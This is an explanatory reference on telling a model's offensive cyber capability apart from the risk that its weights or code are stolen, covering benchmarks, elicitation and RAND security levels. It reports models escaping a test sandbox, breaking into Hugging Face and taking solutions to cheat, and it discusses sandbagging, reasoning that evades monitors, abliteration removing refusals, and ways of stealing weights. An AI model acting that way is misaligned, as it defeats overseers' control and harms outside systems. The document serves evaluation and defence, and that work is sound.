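# Telling a language model's offensive cyber capabilities apart from the risk that its weights or source code are stolen

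## Two different questions: what the model can do, and what can be taken

A frontier language model, one at or near the best of its time, raises two security problems that reports often treat as one. People may use the model to break into computer systems, or they may break into the developer's systems and steal the model. Evaluators study misuse by giving the model attack tasks and recording how far it gets. They study theft risk by examining the servers, staff and access rules of the organisation that holds the model. If the model does worryingly well on the attack tasks, the developer can limit who may use it and for what. After a break-in, the developer needs to repair its own defences.

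### What there is to hold

Several things make up a working AI product, and a person can hold one of them without holding the rest.

*Weights* are the numbers a model learns during training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a finished model cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who copies the weights out of the developer's systems (called exfiltration) avoids the cost of training. The thief still needs computing power and the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, though RAND notes that the weights themselves may reveal the architecture. The thief can then run and alter the model, and the developer cannot refuse requests, keep a log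 or close an account.

*Source code* is the human-readable code that trains the model, serves it to customers, and runs the products that use it. Someone who has the training code but not the weights still has to pay for a training run.

A *scaffold*, or harness, is software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work through a long task. *Inside Claude Code* describes the scaffold of Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, as having more than 40 tools for jobs such as reading files, running commands and fetching web pages, each with its own permission gate. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) attributes at least some of the product's abilities to this software and not to the underlying model. A rival who copies a scaffold can use it to strengthen a different model, but the scaffold does nothing without a model to run it with.

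*Algorithmic insights* are the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to train and run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, includes scaffolding methods in this category but excludes weights. The same insight may be in a code file, an internal document and a researcher's memory, so insights overlap with source code and are much harder to secure. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, while a stolen insight helps the thief build later models, provided they have the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had obtained the method before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained from then on.

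Most customers hold none of these. They have *API access*, which means they send text to the developer's servers through an application programming interface and receive text back. In a statement in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, one company gives control over weights and source code as its reason for offering models this way. API access also keeps the developer's *safeguards* in force. These are refusal training, classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring, and account controls. Customers can still copy some of the model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called *distillation*.

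### Offensive cyber capability and artefact security

*Offensive cyber capability* is what a model can do in an attack on computer systems when testers try to get its best performance. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not permit, and an *exploit* is the code or series of steps that takes advantage of it. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's vendor and the wider security community have not yet found or fixed.

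The developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, largely agree that two abilities warrant extra precautions. One is giving people with little expertise enough help to mount sophisticated attacks, and the other is carrying out an attack from start to finish without a human. Nearly every member, including OpenAI with its "High" and "Critical" levels, also treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker. All of these describe what a model can do, so moving its weights to a more secure building would not change them.

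Capability alone does not establish risk. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, a skill becomes dangerous when it weakens an obstacle between a particular actor and a specified harm. A novice and a state hacking unit start with different obstacles, so the same model can add very different amounts to what each can do. Defenders use the same skills, because they must find a flaw before they can patch it. CSIS also points out that performance varies with prompts, tools, scaffolds and time. An attack score therefore describes the model together with the equipment testers gave it.

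*Artefact security* is how well an organisation protects weights, code and know-how against a given class of attacker. RAND grades protection on five levels because defences that stop an amateur may not slow an intelligence service. Findings about artefact security describe people, machines and rules. For instance, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, in The Indian Express, reports that five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told reporters that anybody there with access to its code could see the technical details of many company projects. The article also covers the arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom US prosecutors charged with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme working. A recorder could capture know-how from conversations, though hardly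 a file of weights, whether or not the company's models can hack.

### One phrase, two meanings

"Cybersecurity risk" can refer either to a model's offensive capabilities or to the risk that its weights or source code are stolen. In *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, Nolan (2026) reported on a draft blog post in which Anthropic attributed unprecedented cybersecurity risks to its coming model, Claude Mythos. Anthropic meant that attackers could use such models to exploit vulnerabilities faster than defenders could cope. But the draft reached the press because Anthropic had left it in a publicly searchable data store, among close to 3,000 unpublished files, and a reader could easily think "cybersecurity risk" referred to that exposure. The exposure was unrelated to the model's capabilities, since the same mistaken setting would have exposed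 the announcement of a model that couldn't hack at all.

The phrase "the model leaked" is even looser. It was literally true of Meta's language model LLaMA in March 2023. Meta had given the model and its weights to researchers approved case by case. CyberScoop reported that someone then posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread across the internet. In the Mythos case, outsiders obtained a description of what a model could do, not the model itself, and in the Claude Code case they obtained a scaffold.

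"Stolen" is also ambiguous. Symantec researchers, quoted in Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), write of "the stolen model" when attackers send requests to someone else's running model through an unprotected server or a stolen API key, though the owner still has the model and pays for its use. Weights and code can also be confused. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters story, covers a US congressman's letters to AI companies about the theft of weights, but its headline refers to sensitive code. Alper adds that few cases of weight theft are known, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies distilling their models. A reader who sees a claim that a foreign company "took" an American model should check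 whether it means weight theft or distillation.

### Four cases

Capability and protection vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Well protected | Exposed |
|---|---|---|
| **Capable in attack** | Attackers must mostly go through ordinary access, where safeguards apply | A thief gets a strong attack tool and can remove its safeguards |
| **Weak in attack** | Theft is difficult and would add little to anyone's attacks | Theft is easy, and the loss is mainly commercial |

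Outsiders can often tell which row a model belongs in, because developers publish results of attack tests, but they seldom know enough about its defences to choose a column. RAND acknowledges that developers cannot responsibly share much of the information that shapes those defences. A model's row can also change over time. RAND lists LLaMA among the one or two known cases in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently. Compared with the models of late 2026, LLaMA probably belongs in the bottom right-hand cell, because an attacker can download far stronger models for free.

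Those free downloads do not fit the table. They are *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone may download, and RAND leaves them out of its study because guarding particular copies of a public file achieves nothing. A recent example is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports Moonshot's claim that K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some closed frontier models in certain categories. Better security at Moonshot would not keep K3 from attackers, because they already have its weights, and anyone can use whatever offensive capabilities it has. Moonshot may still have unreleased models, training code and insights worth stealing.

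Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". Users can stop a model from refusing requests through abliteration, and a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, returns more than 8,000 models. The security firm Mindgard says it needed a week to get an earlier model, Kimi 2.6, past its restrictions and producing dangerous material, some of it on cyberattacks. This is evidence that the restrictions were weak, but capability tests would be needed to measure how well Kimi 2.6 attacks real systems.

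Such tests matter all the more because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Defenders use open-weight models too. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in at the company in July 2026, it turned to them after the guardrails of closed models misclassified its work as an attack.

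### The replacement check

This reference sorts findings with a check of its own devising, which is not an established test. It consists of two imagined swaps:

- Replace the model with a weaker one on the same servers. Would the finding change?
- Move the same model to different servers. Would the finding change?

"Servers" here means the whole environment that holds the model, including staff, permissions and buildings. The scaffold and testing budget stay the same throughout.

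A vulnerability-finding score measures offensive cyber capability. In an invented example, testers give a model 40 programs with known flaws, and it finds the flaws in 25 of them. A weaker model on the same machines would find fewer, but the same model in another data centre would find about 25 again. The score depends on the model, so spending more on guards or encryption would not change it.

In a penetration test of a weight store, an organisation has specialists attempt a break-in. They might trick an engineer into revealing a password, discover that the engineer's account can read the full weight files, and copy one. They would have copied the file just as easily if it had contained a weaker model. They would have failed or needed another route if no single account could read the full files. The result is a finding about artefact security because it depends on the servers' access controls.

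Some findings concern both questions, and some concern neither. If a customer carelessly publishes an API key and a criminal uses it, neither swap undoes the mistake, because the fault lies in how the customer handled the key. If a model breaks out of a test environment, either swap might change the result.

### Where the questions meet

The check sorts findings but doesn't rank them, and a security finding matters more when the model is more capable. The specialists in the example copy the file either way, but the theft of a model that can find zero-days would concern governments, while the theft of a weak one would mostly be a legal problem for the company. RAND accordingly gives danger to public safety as one reason it is critical to secure a model's weights. Developers' safety frameworks tie security requirements to capability thresholds for the same reason.

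Theft also changes which capability test is relevant. Customers use the model with its safeguards on, so a test of the finished product, including its refusals, is a fair guide to what they can get from it. A thief with the weights can train the refusals away and run the model without the developer's monitoring. A test in which evaluators removed the safeguards and tried hard to get the model's best performance is a better guide to what the thief can get from it.

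The two questions also overlap when a model that no one has stolen breaks into other systems itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face. By CSIS's account, they exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, gave themselves wider permissions, moved from system to system and took test solutions that helped them cheat. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, published by the research group Epoch AI, writes that cyber benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested that frontier models were capable of such an attack. According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), critics in the industry attributed many of the year's incidents to security lapses at the companies. Both explanations can be true of the Hugging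 Face attack, since a weaker model would probably not have escaped and a more secure environment might have contained the stronger one.

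## Measuring what a model can do in an attack

Tests of offensive cyber capability follow the same basic steps. Evaluators decide which attacks worry them, choose tasks that represent those attacks, and give the model tools and a budget. They switch off its safeguards, run each task more than once, and compare the results with those of human experts and earlier models. Then they decide what conclusions the results support, which is difficult because a mistake at any earlier step can make the model look much more or less capable than it is.

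### From a worry to a claim that evidence can support

The claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk is too vague to test. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could break it into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence an outsider can check. This produces a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, which has long been familiar in nuclear energy and aviation. The template uses an *inability argument*, which holds that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards.

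The chain starts with a threat model, which names an attacker, a method and a target. In an example from Goemans and colleagues, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to argue that the model cannot raise this person to the next level of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice". They recommend starting with the easiest attacks, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

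Evaluators can't test this on a real power grid, so they use *proxy tasks*, which are practical to run and should predict performance in a real attack. The template uses two sets of *capture-the-flag* challenges, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. The solver has to break into a system to recover a hidden string of characters, the flag, so a computer can mark the answer.

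A score on these challenges means little without a human baseline. Ideally, evaluators would have non-experts and apprentices attempt the same challenges using only internet search. In a hypothetical example, non-experts solve 10% of them and apprentices solve 35%. The claim holds if non-experts working with the model then solve 15%, still well short of the apprentices, but fails if they solve 40%.

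The claim also holds only if the challenges resemble the attack, the baselines are right, and the testers elicited the model's full capability. Goemans and colleagues write each condition into the case as a claim that needs its own evidence. They also list *defeaters*, reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence for it. For example, a developer eager to launch may choose tasks its model does badly at, so outsiders should review the choice. A state may also train the model on a private collection of vulnerabilities and so get more out of it than the evaluators did. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold low enough to leave a margin for that.

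Some attacks may be unlike any seen before, and no one can write proxy tasks for them. For these, the template relies on monitoring after release and on the developer's ability to take the model offline. Under the template, the safety case for an open-source model needs more foresight from the start, because a developer cannot effectively withdraw the model once people have copied it.

The template's conclusion can't be supported for the strongest models of late 2026. OpenAI, for example, puts its GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The same chain of reasoning can still support a finding that a model *is* capable, and that finding needs less evidence. One verified break-in shows the capability under the test's conditions. A failure might be due to the model, the tools, the time limit or a refusal, so an argument that the model is incapable has to rule out the last three.

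### What each kind of test adds

*Question sets* are the easiest tests to run. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known set, WMDP, as mainly a multiple-choice proxy for hazardous knowledge. A high score shows that a model can recognise correct statements about attack techniques, but the model may be unable to carry out those techniques.

*Capture-the-flag challenges* require the model to act. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that on OpenAI's challenges, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. But each challenge is designed to have a solution, and finding the flag confirms that the model has solved it, whereas an attacker facing a real company's network can't be sure that a way in exists.

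*Known vulnerabilities* bring the tasks closer to real software. In CyberGym the model must reproduce a documented flaw, and OpenAI reports a score of 85.6% for its GPT-5.5-Cyber. *ExploitGym* (2026) describes a harder test of 898 tasks drawn from real vulnerabilities in popular software. The model starts with a proof that the flaw exists and must turn that proof into an exploit that gets past common defences and runs code with unauthorised privileges.

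OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), reports that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 30.3%. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work. It scored 48.5%, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The general-purpose Astra had already scored about 10 points higher than GPT-5.6 Cyber. If the test conditions were the same, most of the roughly 16-point gain between the two Cyber models came from a better underlying model rather than the specialist training.

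ExploitGym hands the model the flaw, so it does not test whether the model could have found one. CyberDualEval separates these skills by dividing each of its 430 tasks into three phases:

- In *security analysis* the model receives source code without a description of the flaw, and has to find and explain a vulnerability.
- In *proof-of-concept generation* it receives the description too, and has to produce a minimal demonstration that the bug is real, such as a file that crashes the program.
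- In *exploit generation* it has to use the bug to do harm, for instance by running its own code on the target or stealing a secret.

The model starts each phase with no memory of the others. For 401 of the 1,290 phases, Saebo and colleagues can also check automatically whether the answer is right. For most proofs of concept and exploits, they run the submission against a vulnerable and a patched copy of the program and give credit only if it works on the first and fails on the second. In many tasks, the model has to obtain a newly generated random secret. A model therefore can't pass by remembering an old answer or by accidentally finding a different bug.

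Saebo and colleagues also measured how much a proof of concept helps an attacker. Security experts graded each one from 1, which merely triggers the bug, to 4, which achieves the attacker's aim or nearly does. The researchers then asked two open-weight models to write exploits with and without a working proof of concept to start from. With a grade 4 proof of concept, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded 26 times out of 27, up from 15 without one. With a grade 3 proof of concept, MiMo V2.6 Pro succeeded 18 times out of 24, up from 11. A model that can write proofs of concept may therefore be able to do most of an attacker's work, or only to crash programs.

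*Cyber ranges* are simulated networks in which the model has to chain many steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a range with 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 runs, and a later checkpoint of the model completed it in 6 of 10.

A model that is good at every step of a long attack can still fail to complete it. If a model succeeded at each step 95% of the time and could never recover from a mistake, it would finish 32 steps in only about 19% of runs. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports a gap of this kind in GPT-5.6 Sol, which averaged 94% on short network-attack tasks and 85% on short vulnerability tasks, but only 27% on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multi-stage operations. The newer GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on the same operations and completed nine of the ten at least once. An evaluator who looked only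 at these multi-stage results might assume that Astra had improved at every part of an attack, but on short tasks that involve evading detection, it scored 52% and Sol scored 51%.

A test on *real systems with unplanted vulnerabilities* may have no solution. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes how to make such a test repeatable. Each challenge has an environment (such as a current phone or database with its normal defences), an objective (such as reading a protected file) and a configuration, which fixes the model's starting access, tools and budget. Nobody tells the model where to look. It succeeds if it recovers a hidden value that only a real breach would reveal.

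Irregular also plants markers to detect partial progress. For example, it may install an app with a unique name on a phone. A web browser has no legitimate access to the list of apps on the device, so if the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably bypassed the browser's restrictions, even if it never reaches the objective.

Because no one knows the solution in advance, Irregular has to predict how hard each challenge is. Astra and Sol attempted the same 226.

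| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

The predictions look rough, since Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular warns that any single prediction can be wrong and that readers should judge capability across the whole set. The overall rise is much more convincing than the difference between any two rows.

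How much a single discovery shows also depends on the test conditions. Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run code, but Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, the barrier that normally confines a compromised page. An attacker would need a second flaw to get past it. Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. However, OpenAI reports that in expert-led assessments Astra ran code in hardened browsers through previously unknown flaws. The experts' guidance may explain the difference, or the two companies may mean different things by "hardened".

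Developers also report what their models find in software that millions of people use. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. They also used it to write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. NDTV reports that 588 of those vulnerabilities were previously unknown. These results are strong evidence of ability and useful to defenders, but they are weaker as measurement because the total depends on which programs the researchers chose and how long they looked. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) provides the best comparison, reporting 166 kernel exploits for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same testing system.

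*Human uplift studies* have some participants attempt the tasks with the model and others without it, and the difference in their results is the uplift. Of all the tests, these studies come closest to answering the template's question about the non-expert. They are also expensive, and volunteers may lack a criminal's determination. Goemans and colleagues add that a chat-based study can miss cases where an attacker with some skill gets further by building an automated agent around the model than by talking to it, so they want automated tests too. They also point out that a model might increase the number of attacks without making any attacker more skilled, which a study of skill would not detect.

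### Getting the model's best performance

*Elicitation* is the work of bringing out what a model can do. How much of it a test needs depends on the threat model. A novice will probably type questions into a chat window, so a simple set-up may be realistic. A well-funded team will build a scaffold, refine its prompts, and perhaps fine-tune the model (train it further) on examples of successful attacks. Evaluators can use the same kind of fine-tuning to imitate someone who has stolen the weights.

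Goemans and colleagues describe a loop for meeting the most demanding standard. Testers run the model on practice tasks and read the transcripts for failures unrelated to ability, such as a mistyped command or a tool that returns nothing. They then change the prompts, scaffold or training and try again, until such failures stop and further work brings little improvement. The practice tasks have to be different from the final ones so that the testers don't tune their set-up to the tasks used for the final measurement.

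The budget needs the same care. Saebo and colleagues allowed five million tokens for each phase and left each model's reasoning effort at its default. OpenAI reports the highest score a model reached at any effort setting. Both choices are reasonable, since the default is closer to what an ordinary user would get and the maximum to what a determined attacker would. But readers can't compare the two sets of scores directly.

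Testers have to remove a model's safeguards to measure its full ability. OpenAI estimates a model's maximal capability by running ExploitGym without the classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity in its products. Switching off a classifier doesn't undo refusal training, so testers also need to use a version of the model trained to comply or check that the model tried every task.

A comparison with an earlier model is fair only if both models have the same tasks, tools and budget. Irregular adds that tests on real systems must also take place at the same time. If one model attempts a challenge in June and another in September, someone may have published the flaw in between, which would make the second model's task easier.

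### What three successes in ten runs support

A language model's results vary from run to run, so a single attempt is weak evidence of what it can do. In AISI's testing, Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 runs, which gives an estimated success rate of 30%, with large uncertainty.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments. If a model succeeds in three of ten runs, the exact binomial interval extends from about 7% to about 65%. At a true rate of 7%, three or more successes would have about a 2.5% chance of occurring, and at 65%, three or fewer would be equally unlikely. The result is therefore compatible with a model that usually fails and with one that succeeds in nearly two runs out of three. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the interval would shrink to between 21% and 40%.

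The later checkpoint's 6 successes in 10 runs give an interval of about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the first. If the two checkpoints were equally good and succeeded in nine of the twenty runs between them, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The later checkpoint may well have been better, but establishing that would take more evidence, such as results from other tests or another fifty runs of each checkpoint.

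Mythos Preview did complete the range, which may matter more for a risk assessment than the exact rate, because an attacker who fails can often try again. Even at the bottom of the interval, ten independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. On SRE-Bench, which tests working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. Which figure to use depends on whether the threat model allows retries, since someone attacking a closely watched network may get only one attempt.

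The same arithmetic limits claims that a model can't complete an attack, since a model that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate of up to 31%. All of these intervals apply only to the range and set-up that AISI used. More runs on that range would make its rate more precise, but only tests on a variety of ranges would show how far the result carries over to other networks.

### How results mislead

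A model can score low because it refuses tasks, even if it is able to do them. In CyberDualEval, five of the seven closed models, including Astra, refused every proof-of-concept and exploit phase and so scored zero on risky tasks, while three open-weight models succeeded on 59% to 64% of them. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra wrote exploits for more than two-fifths of ExploitGym's vulnerabilities, so its zero doesn't show that it is a worse attacker than models anyone can download. Saebo and colleagues score refusals separately from success. In the logs, 863 of Astra's 865 refusals came before it had done any work.

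A model may be able to do a task that it refuses. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of a set of advanced security requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 1.5%. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1% and Sol, with its production safeguards off, scored 30.3%. The two models had nearly the same abilities, but Sol almost always declined the security requests. Evaluators should therefore report refusals separately from failed attempts and repeat the test on a version of the model that complies.

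Safeguards that act partway through a run are harder to spot. In CyberDualEval, 99.5% of closed models' refusals came from the provider's filters or a switch to another model, rather than from the model declining in its own words. When a filter stopped Claude Opus 5.5, for example, Anthropic's service passed the request to the older Opus 5. A tester who missed the switch would attribute the result to the wrong model. Opus 4.8 used an average of nearly 247,000 tokens before a filter stopped it, and in eight of the stopped phases it had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace. Testers therefore need to log every message from the provider and inspect the files a run leaves behind, as well as arrange access with the filters off.

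*Contamination* raises scores. A model that saw a vulnerability and its published exploit during training may be recalling the answer. The usual sign is a lower score on newer material. On ExploitBench, which uses historical vulnerabilities, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. OpenAI then built a version from flaws dating from June to August 2026, and the scores fell to 39.0% and 5.5%. The models may have remembered the older exploits, though the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. Testers can avoid contamination by using new or unpublished tasks, but only until the answers become public. A model can also obtain answers during the test, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face, so testers need to check how a model reached its solution as well as whether the solution works.

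A *saturated* test is one that the best models nearly always pass. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench puts it ahead of Sol, but the test can't measure by how much, and an even stronger model would get the same score. On the recent vulnerabilities, Astra's score was seven times Sol's. When scores cluster near the top, the evaluator has to move to harder tasks. FrontierCyber's Elite challenges currently have the opposite problem, since two models that both score zero may differ greatly in ability.

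Transcripts can reveal a weak scaffold. For example, the model loses track of what it found an hour earlier, or repeats a command because the tool cut off the output. If the score jumps with a different scaffold, the software around the model was limiting the earlier score. Saebo and colleagues ran the Claude models in Claude Code, the GPT models in OpenAI's Codex and the open-weight models in a generic agent. This is a sensible way to test products as people use them, but some of the differences between the models may come from the tools. To compare the models alone, an evaluator should run each of them in several scaffolds.

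A token budget is too small if many runs end because they run out of tokens, or if the success rate is still climbing at that point. CyberDualEval counts a phase as a failure if it uses up its budget without a valid answer, which is fair as long as claims based on the result include the budget. Plotting successes against tokens spent shows whether the curve has flattened. If it hasn't, the score is a lower bound, and an attacker with more money should expect to do better.

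The last problem is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms, perhaps to avoid restrictions. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. They recommended checking for it by fine-tuning the model on examples of success, because a model that is hiding a skill should improve abruptly when trained to use it. A score unexpectedly below the trend from earlier, smaller models would be another clue. Neither check is conclusive, since the training examples may be poor and the trend may have broken for other reasons.

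Testers can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it is holding back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on models reasoning about how testers will grade them. But OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring. Reasoning without such signs is therefore weaker evidence that a model isn't holding back than it was for earlier models, so fine-tuning checks matter more for any claim that a model *can't* do something.

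### Stating the result

A defensible claim about a model's capabilities includes the test conditions. For example, Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges on real systems, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same snapshot, and neither model solved any in the hardest group. "Astra can hack phones and databases" overstates this result, and "Astra scored 38%" is close to useless. A full report would also include the scaffold, the budget, the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards, and who ran the test and on what terms. Irregular, for instance, worked with OpenAI on its evaluation of Astra.

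Even a carefully worded claim about a model's offensive capabilities doesn't cover who can obtain the model or how well its files are guarded. OpenAI at first offered GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers it had approved for advanced security work, but the model's ExploitGym score would be the same 48.5% if anyone could use it. To test how well the files are guarded, evaluators have to attack the developer.

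## Testing how well weights and source code are protected

Before attacking anything, an assessor needs to know what the developer holds, where every copy is, and which attackers the defences should stop. Testers can't attack a copy that nobody has told them about. The assessor then compares the defences with a benchmark, tries to break them, and reports what is still unprotected.

### Listing every copy

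RAND names five settings in which a developer has to protect weights, which are training, research, internal use, the public API, and installations that another organisation runs for itself. One model may have copies in all five, along with backups and half-trained versions. For example, a developer might list four copies of a model, with one on a training cluster, two in data centres that serve customers and one in a customer's private installation. A search of its network might then find a fifth, which a researcher made for an experiment and forgot. Because a thief needs only one copy, the forgotten one determines how secure the model is if it has the weakest protection.

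Tests of how well weights are protected also need to cover laptops. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own machines.

Lists of source code and algorithmic insights are longer, because the same insight can be in several places at once. Following Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, an assessor can record how large and complex each insight is, who needs it, where it is kept, and whether outsiders could infer it from the product. Internal AI tools also belong on the list, because a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show employees material they have no permission to open.

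### Choosing the attacker

No system is secure against everyone, so the assessor has to specify the kind of attacker. RAND's five classes of *operational capacity* describe the size of an operation, not who is behind it.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with some training, for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
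| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an employee with access | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state groups on standard operations | 100 specialists, for a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, for years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND puts insiders and crime syndicates in one class because stopping either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. An insider usually has far less money and expertise than a syndicate but starts with access to the systems. The claim that a company is "secure against China" is too vague to test, because a single country can appear in more than one class. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets.

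RAND asked 32 experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method of attack. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and a 5 means more than 80%. Bribing an employee scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Planting a spy as a job candidate scores 1 up to OC3, then 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. The scores assume the target is an average technology company with only basic security, and they apply to a single operation against it. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. Fifty independent operations with a 5% chance each would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

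### The ways in

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 *attack vectors*, or methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. The 2026 report on insights lists 44, in the same nine categories.

| Category | Example | Vectors for weights | Vectors for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting a zero-day | 4 | 3 |
| Compromising credentials | Tricking an employee into revealing a password | 4 | 3 |
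| Undermining access control | Exploiting a flaw in the log-in software | 4 | 2 |
| Bypassing the security system | Finding a copy with weaker protection | 3 | 2 |
| AI-specific attacks | Sending a prompt that makes a server run code | 5 | 5 |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | Tapping a line | 3 | 9 |
| Physical access | Breaking into a data centre | 7 | 9 |
| Supply chain | Hiding malicious code in a software library | 3 | 4 |
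| Human intelligence | Bribing an employee | 5 | 7 |
| Total | | 38 | 44 |

The first four categories, which cover ordinary digital break-ins, shrink from 15 vectors to 10, while eavesdropping, physical access and human intelligence together grow from 15 to 25. Part of the change comes from how each report groups its entries, but eavesdropping and personal contact are also much better ways to steal know-how than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count six vectors as new, including coaxing information out of staff, recruiting former employees and looking over someone's shoulder.

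Most of these methods have been used outside the laboratory. RAND included a method if it found evidence of a real attack, if several experts vouched for secret attacks, or if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely. Some methods are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Eight of the 38 methods are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals may never have considered them.

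The categories are often separate routes to the same file. Extra spending on software security does nothing about a bribed technician.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each *security level* by the attacker it should stop, so SL3 should stop OC3 attackers. It then lists the minimum measures a system needs to reach each level. Each level also includes the measures from all lower levels.

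At SL1 the developer encrypts the weights, limits and logs access to them, and requires a second proof of identity to log in to sensitive accounts. Many of these measures come with a modern cloud service. RAND considers these measures sufficient only against the most trivial attackers.

At SL2 the developer keeps the weights on servers and off laptops. It also keeps the decryption keys in a dedicated system, polices stray copies, hires an accredited outside firm to test the defences, and has a qualified team on call around the clock. SL2 does not cover threats from insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

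SL3 adds protection against insiders. The developer keeps the weights in a few central places, and even authorised staff can't read the files directly. They can work only through software that runs or fine-tunes the model without revealing its weights, in a secure environment that limits how much data can leave, or on isolated computers in a room where nobody may carry storage devices in or out. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make copies. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and the developer runs background checks on all employees.

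SL3 also introduces *independent security layers*, barriers that should each hold even if an attacker has defeated all the others. SL3 requires two layers, SL4 four, and SL5 eight.

By SL4 the developer can no longer trust software alone at critical points. It stores the weights in a physically separate setup, bans phones nearby, and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. It also uses *confidential computing*, in which a chip decrypts and uses the weights inside a protected area and releases only the model's answers. In mid-2024 RAND said this technology was not yet ready for production. The security team has about 100 people and can overrule the product teams.

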